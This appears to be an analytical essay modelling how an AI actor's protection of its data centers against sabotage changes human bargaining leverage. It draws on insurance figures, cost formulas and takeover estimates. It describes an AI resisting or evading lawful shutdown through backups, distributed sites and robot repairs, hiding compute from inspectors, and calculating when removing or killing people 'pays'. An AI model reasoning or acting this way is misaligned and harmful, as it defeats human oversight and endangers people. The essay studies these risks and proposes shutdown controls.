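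If the actor would buy the copies, the power plant and the spare parts anyway, it would spend only the remaining $273 million, or 2.5% of output, specifically to protect against sabotage. If it would also divide its compute among smaller sites to find electricity or avoid storms, the only added expense would be the extra hardening, at 0.8% of output. People who wanted at least 1% of output could reach a deal with an actor that would otherwise spend 5.8% on protection, but not with one that would spend only 0.8%.

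So ordinary engineering may affect people's leverage more than anything the actor does about sabotage. However, owners keep building larger single sites despite the tornadoes, which suggests that the risk from weather alone doesn't outweigh the advantages of large sites.

### What insurers charge

Insurance prices give a rough idea of the size of the threat today. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) found that American businesses paid an average of $27 per $1 million of terrorism coverage in 2025 when it was part of a wider policy. Separate terrorism policies, which owners at higher risk tend to buy, cost $554 per $1 million.

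At the higher rate, covering a $44 billion site would cost about $24 million a year, or 0.2% of its output. The earlier example with 20 sites and month-long outages gives a loss of 2.1%, or about $230 million per gigawatt. If insurers charge at least what they expect to pay out, today's threat is much smaller than the one in the example. Insurers also seem far more worried about other dangers, since terrorism averages only 2.3% to 2.8% of the premium in wider policies that charge for it.

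These prices could understate the danger, because the government shares the cost of large attacks. If it certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's losses for the year pass $200 million, it pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. As of September 2025 it had never certified one, according to Sartain's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2025). The policies can also exclude relevant attacks. Lockton's *Political Violence Market Update 2026* (2026) says that sabotage and terrorism policies typically require a political, religious or ideological motive, so they might not cover sabotage by an employee angry about pay.

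Falling prices for terrorism insurance are weak evidence that the threat has fallen. The price of American terrorism and sabotage coverage fell 10.4% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Falling rates, rising opportunity in the U.S. terrorism insurance market* (Snider, 2026). Risk & Insurance's *Crisis Management Teams Navigate Surge in Threats as Terrorism Insurance Prices Fall* attributes the decline to competition and a long period without major losses, not to a lower estimate of the risk. An insurance broker told Insurance Journal that no American terrorism loss had moved the market in 25 years, according to Claims Journal's *Buyer’s Market* (2026).

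The insurance market for data centers may be turning against buyers. Lockton's *Data Centre Market Update* (2026) described favorable conditions for buyers in the first quarter, but by late May the law firm McGuireWoods saw a hardening market with new exclusions in *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026).

Insurers can't cover a whole AI site against terrorism at any of these prices. Marsh, another broker, puts the available terrorism coverage at $1 billion to $4 billion per insured risk. Even the largest general insurance packages cover at most $8.5 billion, for projects worth up to $25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that as much as half the value of the largest campuses may be uninsured.

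The richest owners therefore carry much of the risk themselves, and some are put off by the price of full insurance even where they could buy more. They seem to think they could survive losing a site worth tens of billions of dollars, or at least that such a loss is too unlikely to stop them building one. An AI actor richer than any of them could presumably take the same view.

### How more attacks can end leverage

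The actor described earlier can move from 20 sites and 30-day outages to 100 sites and three-day outages. The table shows how its decision depends on the number of attempted attacks, 5% of which succeed.

| Attempts per year | Loss without protection | Loss with protection | Most it would pay for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1% | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| 250 | 5.1% | 0.10% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 0.41% | 20% |

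With 100 sabotage attempts, protection saves about 2% of output, so the actor buys it if it costs 1% of output but not if it costs 5%. At 5%, people keep their leverage, and a deal that stopped every attack would be worth up to 2.1% of output to the actor.

Now suppose people try to increase their leverage by attacking ten times as often. Protection saves 20% of output, so the actor buys the 5% package too. Afterward, even a deal that stopped all 1,000 attempts would be worth only 0.41%, so people have about a fifth of the leverage they started with.

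The saboteurs' leverage would have peaked just below 250 attempts a year, when ending the attacks completely was worth about 5% of output. Once the actor has protected itself, they would need 5,000 attempts a year, 50 times as many as before, to threaten the 2.1% of output that 100 attempts once did.

Deals to stop only some attacks fail even earlier. Suppose protection costs 0.8% of output, people make 100 attempts a year and someone offers to stop half of them. Protection against the other half would still prevent losses of about 1% of output, so the actor buys it anyway. The offer is then worth only half of the 0.04% of output that would still be lost with protection. A deal can replace protection only if it stops so many attacks that protection would cost more than it saves, which scattered individuals can't promise.

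The actor can't protect itself quickly. Epoch AI found that large sites took, or should take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. People could bargain during that time, but a truce would let the actor finish its new sites undisturbed. Fearon's commitment problem would then arise, because the actor could break its promises once people had lost their leverage. People would do better to ask for something the actor couldn't take back later.

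### Attack costs against protection costs

Attackers and defenders will both get better tools, including AI, so cheaper protection is not enough to end human leverage for good. How the costs of attack and protection change over time matters more than either cost in a single year.

Suppose the number of successful attacks is multiplied by *a* each year, while better protection divides the damage from each one by *p*. After *t* years, the yearly loss is

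*L*<sub>t</sub> = *L*<sub>0</sub> × (*a*/*p*)<sup>t</sup>

The protected actor initially loses 0.04% of output a year. If successful attacks double every year and protection stops improving, the loss returns to 2.1% in under six years. If protection instead cuts the damage from each attack by a third every year (*p* = 1.5), this takes between 13 and 14 years. If protection halves the damage from each attack every year, the loss stays at 0.04%.

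An actor can achieve this halving by doubling its number of equal sites every year, because each site then holds half the share of the total it held before. Growing by building larger sites doesn't have this effect. The average value of a data center project has risen from $150 million to $3 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge*, so one successful attack can now destroy much more.

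Guarding a site is probably getting cheaper. Dunton reports that owners want to replace fixed guard posts with cameras, sensors and remote monitoring, and that some say AI has cut their false alarms by up to 90%. A drop from 100 false alarms a night to ten would let a guard check each one instead of starting to ignore them. But the long waits for transformers and turbines described earlier show that not every part of the package follows this trend.

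Pool Re, which reinsures terrorism risk in Britain, considers it highly likely that any terrorist attack on a British data center would come from an individual or small cell using simple means (*Terrorism Threat to Data Centres*, 2026). It thinks that more sophisticated physical plots are possible, but that their complexity would give the police more chances to stop them.

Pool Re also judged that any cyberattack that seriously disrupted a data center would probably need state backing. It based this on intelligence up to January 2026, ten months before the FBI warned about ARTEX. If tools like ARTEX spread faster than owners can patch their software, the number of successful cyberattacks could grow much faster than the number of successful physical attacks.

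Protection therefore seems likely to stay ahead of individuals who attack buildings, at least while the AI actor keeps adding sites. It is much harder to tell whether protection will stay ahead of software attacks, because the same improvements in AI help both sides. The actor could have better models than its attackers, but they need to find only one fault in any of its systems.

### Disasters that extra sites don't prevent

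The package in the example makes ordinary attacks about 50 times less damaging but does little about a common-cause failure. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling 20% of capacity for 100 days, as in an earlier calculation. Then 100 attempts a year add an expected loss of about 0.55% of output, over ten times the 0.04% from ordinary attacks, and 1,000 attempts add 5.5%.

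In that case, more attacks wouldn't end people's leverage. The actor would buy the package and still lose almost 6% of its output a year. It would then look for protection against shared faults, such as running different software at different sites, which the budget doesn't include. The conclusion that attackers undermine their own leverage by attacking more holds only if the largest possible disaster is small or very unlikely.

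Insurers don't seem sure that protection is cheap enough to end human leverage. The American association of state insurance regulators told the U.S. Department of the Treasury that private insurers wouldn't consistently offer meaningful terrorism coverage without government support. The government-backed program limits combined payments by insurers and government to $100 billion a year, which would not fully cover the destruction of three $44 billion sites. According to Global Reinsurance, insurers also can't assess data center sabotage using only their usual assumptions about how far a blast spreads. A model built around one damaged location would not account for a fault that reached every location.

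The AI actor might give up a lot to avoid a 5.5% loss, but because of the assurance problem, it may still find nobody who can promise to prevent the disaster.

### Workers who refuse

People also have to build and guard the extra sites and make the parts for them. If they refuse, *K* rises or the actor can't buy protection at all.

Technicians' refusal to work can do more damage than sabotage. If 2% of a site's working servers break each month and nobody repairs them, the site loses an average of about 11% of its capacity over the first year. That is more than five times the loss from 100 attempted attacks on the unprotected sites. Adding buildings doesn't solve this, because they need technicians too.

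An AI actor could often end a refusal to work by raising pay, since labor is a small part of its costs. Suppose each gigawatt depends on 1,000 workers. Paying each an extra $100,000 a year would cost $100 million, or 0.9% of the gigawatt's annual output. That large concession would benefit only the workers. A refusal would give leverage to people in general only if the workers turned down the money and held out for something everyone wanted.

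Widespread refusal to work is unlikely while most people accept their arrangement with the AI actor, because most workers would presumably accept it too. It becomes more likely if the actor breaks the arrangement. Refusal is therefore more useful to a majority defending the arrangement than to a minority opposing it.

Workers can also refuse quietly. Pool Re sees a "realistic possibility" (defined as a 40% to 54% chance) that staff at British data centers could pose an insider threat, for example by letting an attacker in. A larger security budget wouldn't help much if the actor spent it on guards who sympathized with the attackers.

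### Conditions instead of a date

Forecasts of when AI could do without human labor range from less than ten years to never, so any date for the end of human leverage would be a guess. Watching for the conditions that would end it is more useful, and these will probably arrive in order of difficulty.

The AI actor must first be able to tolerate the loss of any one site. This depends on how much of its compute the largest site holds and how much of the work can move elsewhere. In late 2025, the 13 large American sites that Epoch AI tracked held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, or just over 1% each on average. Losing one of them for a month would have mattered little to a coalition that controlled most of the world's compute, but it would have mattered to a single company with a large training run there, especially during a race. Once an actor can tolerate such a loss, outsiders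 who can damage only one building at a time have little leverage.

The next condition is that repairs need few people. One test is how long a site could keep 90% of its capacity if nobody entered it. If 2% of working servers broke each month, it could do so for about five months. Robots that could repair 80% of the broken servers would extend this to more than two years. An actor at that stage could outlast most strikes by technicians and would have fewer insiders to worry about. Until then, an actor can be safe from saboteurs but still have to keep its workforce content.

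The last condition is that few people are needed to supply parts. This is the hardest condition to meet because mines and chip plants are harder to automate than data centers. Until it is met, an actor with perfect repair robots and a stockpile of parts would still slowly lose compute if all suppliers refused to sell.

These conditions can also stop holding. If an actor moved its most important work to a few enormous sites, perhaps to win a race, losing one site would be serious again, and saboteurs would regain some leverage without becoming more capable.

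## Whether people are worse or better off once sabotage stops mattering

Once sabotage by individuals can no longer do an AI actor serious harm, the actor won't make concessions to prevent it. People might be worse off because they have lost bargaining power, or better off because the actor has less reason to treat them as a threat.

### The leverage argument

The argument that people would be worse off has four steps:

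1. The AI actor doesn't care what happens to people.
2. It therefore shares with them only when sharing benefits it.
3. As machines take over people's work, the power to do damage becomes one of the last things that make sharing worthwhile.
4. Protection against sabotage removes that power.

The actor would then stop sharing without ever having turned against anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that current trends and incentives could gradually cause a similar loss of people's influence over society, even if no AI were openly hostile. In Jedlička's summary of their account (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI would replace people as workers and economic decision makers, AI-generated material would reshape culture, and states run by AI would work efficiently without citizens taking part.

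Revolt might be the last check on such a state, but Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain it. He thinks they underestimate resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed power looms, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, so they are better evidence that people will resist a new technology than that sabotage helps them.

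Saboteurs who act alone also face the assurance problem, since none can promise that the others will stop. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob could easily overpower him, but he can hold off all twenty if nobody is willing to be among the first six.

Unorganized people can still influence an AI actor if its policies affect how many of them attack. In the earlier example with 20 sites and month-long outages, 100 attempts a year reduce the actor's output by 2.1% and 1,000 attempts reduce it by 21%. Suppose that breaking its agreement with humanity would raise the actor's output by 10% but increase attempts from 100 to 1,000. The actor would lose more than it gained, so it would keep the agreement. With 100 sites and three-day outages, the extra attempts would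 reduce output by less than 0.4%, so it would break the agreement.

In this case, people lose their agreement because of the protection, even though no saboteur ever negotiated with anyone. But this result requires a very large increase in attacks, and it assumes that the actor has no other reason to keep its word.

### Other reasons to treat people well

An AI actor that cared about people even slightly might spare them because it would give up so little by doing so. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. That delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

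Redwood Research puts the chance that AIs would have at least this small motive at about 85%. The motive might come from their training, or from other civilizations that would reward them for sparing people. There is roughly a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs were racing one another or were too impatient to wait. Together, these guesses imply about a 70% chance that people would be spared for this reason. But one reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which would lower the chance of people being spared for this reason to about 10%.

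An AI could also spare people but share little with them. In the reader's example, an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills. It gains 1,000 units from a star it uses itself and 10 from a star it gives to people. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would delay its expansion to save them. But it would lose 990 units by giving them a star, so it would give them only what they needed to live. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a very small motive to spare people might even destroy the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter.

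Trade could give people more than this. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems might benefit from hiring people long after AI could do every job better. They compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use the chips for something more valuable.

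This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI needs most. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein conclude that an AI limited by energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and let people starve.

Their model of conflict shows how trade could keep the peace. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 units and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Peaceful trade gives each side 3 units per round, so after 1,667 rounds trade is worth more to each side than a successful surprise attack.

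This calculation gives future gains the same weight as present ones. If an actor discounts the future steeply enough, no number of rounds makes trade better than attack. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but this is true only for a patient actor. If each round is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only about 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one round a day, an actor that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would prefer to attack.

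Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. They argue that if people could freely destroy AI systems, a person's offer to trade with one would resemble a threat. When the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants, foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese. People who have the power to destroy a trading partner can therefore lose more in trade than they gain in concessions.

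However, Salib and Goldstein also count destruction among the reasons for an AI not to start a war, including the destruction of resources by people who are about to lose. These positions are consistent because the prospect of damage gives the AI a reason not to attack only if people would do the damage solely in response to an attack. Most sabotage by people who reject a settlement would instead be done by a few people however well the AI behaved, so it would give the AI no such reason.

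States can also deter an AI actor, and protection against individuals needn't affect them. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so fighting is worth 40% of the total to each. If individuals would cause a tenth of that destruction and protection prevented it, fighting would be worth 41%. Most of the deterrent would remain unless the same protection also worked against armies.

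The leverage argument therefore applies best to an actor that does not care about people, need their work or trade, or fear states. Against such an actor, people would already have lost most of their bargaining power, and the threat of sabotage would have to make up for that entire loss.

### The provocation argument

There is also an argument that people would be better off if sabotage no longer mattered:

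1. Individuals can cause losses large enough to matter to an unprotected AI actor.
2. The actor can't tell in advance who will attack, and can't make a deal that binds everyone.
3. It therefore has a reason to act against people in general, by watching, disarming or removing them.
4. Protection reduces its losses so much that acting against people is no longer worthwhile.

Cold War strategists worried about a similar problem. In 1959, Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, warned that bombers wouldn't deter an enemy who could destroy them on the ground in a surprise attack. A country with vulnerable weapons has a reason to use them before it loses them. Schelling compared the danger to that of an armed homeowner meeting an armed burglar at night. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Someone who could survive the other's first shot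 would have less reason to shoot first.

By the same reasoning, an AI actor that could easily survive sabotage wouldn't need to act on every suspicion. But Schelling considered the nuclear balance stable only if neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. This meant protecting each country's weapons while leaving its cities exposed. Data centers don't fit this distinction, because an AI actor would fight with the same machines it wanted to preserve. Protecting them would let it wait calmly, but would also let it attack without fearing retaliation.

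Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or cities. Countries have a reason to spare each other's cities because their own are also at risk, but people might have nothing similar to threaten in return. He suggests adapting an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of AI computers. That would deter an AI only if people could still destroy the computers.

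Whether protection would make people freer also depends on the kind of protection. Extra sites and backup copies require nothing of people, but surveillance also protects compute and may be cheaper. Suppose monitoring everyone would cost 0.5% of output and prevent half of all attacks. An actor losing 2.1% of output to sabotage would start monitoring, because it would save about 1.0%. If the actor already had 100 sites and three-day outages, monitoring would save only 0.02% and wouldn't be worth the cost. But if the extra sites would cost 2.5% of output, the actor would monitor people instead of building them.

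The provocation argument is therefore most convincing when the AI actor builds extra sites for other reasons, such as finding electricity. People then benefit from the actor being less fearful without having to persuade it to pay for the sites.

### Motives that protection leaves in place

An AI actor with nothing to fear from saboteurs might still want what people have. Redwood Research's estimates give a rough idea of how much this motive matters compared with fear. They concern a hostile takeover, which is worse than a settlement that most people accept. In a takeover, Redwood expects about 50% of people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%.

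Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk. An AI that didn't care about people might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for materials, killing everyone as a side effect. AIs that wanted to kill people or change them beyond recognition account for about 4 points. The remaining 5 or so come from violence to gain or keep power. Only this last part includes AIs killing people because they see them as a threat, so protection against sabotage could remove at most about a fifth of the extinction risk.

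It could affect a larger share of deaths. Violence to gain or keep power would kill about 25% of people on average in cases where expansion didn't cause extinction, close to the 30% average for expansion. But many of these people would die during the takeover itself, before any settlement existed to protect. Redwood Research calls the whole topic very speculative, and the figures are more reliable for ranking the dangers than for estimating their size.

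The notes support part of the provocation argument. A weaker AI might have to kill more people to take power. An AI that people could still slightly threaten might kill most of them to keep power, a motive that greater security would remove.

The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI might also kill people to stop them from creating rival AIs, and that it would have little reason to leave clever opponents behind. Extra data centers would not do much to remove this motive, because a rival AI could run on someone else's chips. The AI could instead try to control every chip plant, but this would also mean watching people closely.

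Protection can't restrain an actor that has little to lose from conflict. Goldstein leaves extremely powerful AI out of his analysis for this reason, comparing its position to that of people who step on anthills. Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about legal rights, writing that "We are dead either way" if the first AI considered for rights neither needs people nor risks anything by attacking them.

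### Four cases

A simple model can combine the two arguments. Suppose an AI actor is considering whether to remove people permanently. It would gain *r* a year from their land and energy and from the end of any risk that they might build a rival. It would also avoid *s*, the yearly loss from sabotage, but would give up *b*, the yearly value of people's work and trade. During the removal, people would do damage *D* once. The number of years until removal pays for itself is

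*T* = *D* / (*r* + *s* − *b*)

If *b* is greater than *r* and *s* together, removal never pays.

The table uses the earlier estimates of losses from sabotage and gives all values as shares of yearly output. It assumes 100 attempted attacks in an ordinary year, and that removing people would take a year and provoke 1,000 attempts. The vulnerable actor has 20 sites and month-long outages, while the protected one has 100 sites and three-day outages. People's work and trade are worth 1% a year. The indifferent actor wants nothing that people have, so *r* is zero, while the hostile actor would gain 3% a year by removing them.

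| AI actor | Yearly gain from removing people | One-time damage | Years until removal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and indifferent | 1.1% | 21% | 19 |
| Protected and indifferent | −1.0% | 0.41% | Never |
| Vulnerable and hostile | 4.1% | 21% | 5 |
| Protected and hostile | 2.0% | 0.41% | 0.2 |

If the actor is vulnerable to sabotage and indifferent to people's welfare, people have some leverage, and those whose grievances it can easily satisfy may gain. The actor is unlikely to remove everyone for a benefit that arrives after 19 years when guards or surveillance would require fewer resources. Ordinary people who keep to the agreement would probably be worse off, because they would still have to live under surveillance.

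Protection makes an indifferent actor safer to live with. People lose any concessions the actor would have made for fear of sabotage, but the actor also loses its reason to act against them. They keep whatever they get from trade, law or the actor's slight concern for them. People who mainly want to be left alone should therefore prefer a protected actor, though those who mainly want a larger share might not.

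People benefit most from their power to do damage when the actor is vulnerable and hostile, because it would lose a lot by removing them. But this benefit may be temporary, since the actor has a strong reason to protect itself. Once it is protected, it would recover any losses from removing people almost immediately, and people are worse off than in any other case.

The change from vulnerable to protected could itself be dangerous because people have a reason to use their leverage before they lose it. Goldstein points out that the side gaining power may expect this and strike first. A rapid change makes war more likely because it leaves less time to find allies or reach an agreement. An AI actor that became well protected over 20 years might therefore be less dangerous than one that did so over two.

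An actor's attitude also matters less than it appears to in the table. If people's land became worth slightly more than their work and trade, a protected actor that felt no hostility would have the same incentive to remove them as a hostile one. In this example, that would happen once *r* reached only about 1% of yearly output. Industrial growth alone could therefore make an initially indifferent actor dangerous.

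The result for a hostile actor changes if states can also do damage. If states could destroy half a year's output during an attempted removal, whether or not the actor was protected against individuals, removal would leave a vulnerable actor better off after 17 years and a protected one after 25. Protection against individuals would then make people safer even from a hostile actor, because it would end the yearly losses that provoke the actor while leaving most of the deterrent in place.

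The effect on people therefore depends mainly on whether protection against individuals would also stop states. Fences, guards and vetting would stop mainly individuals. A thousand small sites with automated repair might also withstand an army, and would remove much more of what keeps a hostile actor peaceful.

### Police monitoring of AI's opponents

Fear of attacks on data centers has already led American authorities to monitor people who oppose AI lawfully. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a confidential alert issued in December 2025 by a fusion center in Philadelphia, an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The alert warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centers, and that three planned sites in the region could become targets of protests.

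The center admitted it had no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the area. Its evidence included angry social media posts, a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk, although the First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful protest.

Federal agencies and police elsewhere have done similar work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*, which draws on documents obtained by Wired. An intelligence bureau in New York warned that AI might fuel large protests over the next five years, and that these could turn into civil unrest and violent extremism. Tom's Hardware also reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center near their home, so opposition is almost useless for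 identifying the few people who might attack one.

Critics object to both the reasoning and its effects. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that the concerns were legitimate and popular, and that he was troubled to see the fusion center associate AI skeptics with terrorists. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund said intelligence agencies have long treated protest, or simply strong opinions, as a warning of violence. He considers reports of suspicious activity very unreliable because they are often vague and let officers see what they expect to see.

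The authorities had some reason to worry. The shooting at an Indianapolis councilor's home and the alleged attack on a substation in Mesa both came within several months of the Philadelphia alert. But a real threat doesn't justify every way of looking for it, and a person who shares a meme about burning down data centers is very unlikely to try to burn one down.

This supports the claim that fear of sabotage leads to the monitoring of innocent people, but it gives less reason to hope that protection would end the monitoring. Attacks on data centers have so far cost their owners very little, yet the monitoring still happened. Police don't calculate whether watching protesters saves a data center company money, and they would probably face severe criticism if they missed an attack. If an AI actor relied on human police for its security, people might remain under surveillance long after the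 actor had stopped caring about individual attacks.

People in a democracy can at least challenge the police. In 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologized after the state paid a private firm for reports on groups such as opponents of gas drilling. An AI actor that monitored people itself might answer to nobody.

### Sabotage and lawful shutdown

A court and a saboteur could both stop the same data center, but they would affect an AI actor's behavior very differently. A court can follow published rules, hear the actor's side and leave the actor alone if it obeys, while a saboteur may attack however well the actor behaves.

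Sabotage can weaken lawful authority. Salib and Goldstein point out that threatening an AI with punishment achieves little if it already expects people to shut it down. Similarly, an AI actor has less reason to obey a government if individuals will attack it anyway. It may also hide its data centers from inspectors for fear that saboteurs will learn where they are. If it were well protected, it could safely be more open with inspectors.

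The law could ban private attacks on AI systems and still allow a court to order a shutdown after a fair hearing, just as it forbids kidnapping but lets courts send people to prison. Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to the rights they propose, so that AI systems would keep their property and contracts only if they didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous to people.

Several protective measures would also make a lawful shutdown harder. An order to delete a model has to cover every backup copy. If an actor spreads its compute across ten countries, one government can stop only part of it. A site with its own power plant can keep running after the grid operator disconnects it. If robots do all the repairs, there are no technicians to carry out an order or report that the actor ignored it.

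Redundancy, distribution and hardening weaken lawful control only if the authorities rely on the same vulnerabilities as saboteurs. The authorities could have a separate means of control that no individual could use alone. Suppose nine independent officials each hold a key, and any five of them together can order a shutdown. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that an attacker gets at least five that year is about one in 80 million. If each official is independently unavailable 10% of the time, at least five are available more than 99.9% of the time.

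Such a system would protect the AI actor from a lone saboteur while leaving it subject to lawful authority. It would fail if one person could pressure all nine officials, or if the actor could run copies of itself on machines the keys didn't control. The authorities would therefore need to know where the compute was and prevent anyone from secretly building more.

The AI actor might not agree to this. Goldstein explains that a bargain over an off switch is unusually hard to reach because the bargain changes who has power. An actor that accepts the switch becomes weaker and has to trust that people won't use their new power to demand more. Governments can avoid this problem by requiring shutdown controls while companies still own the data centers. If they wait until an AI actor controls the compute and no longer fears sabotage, they will need its consent.
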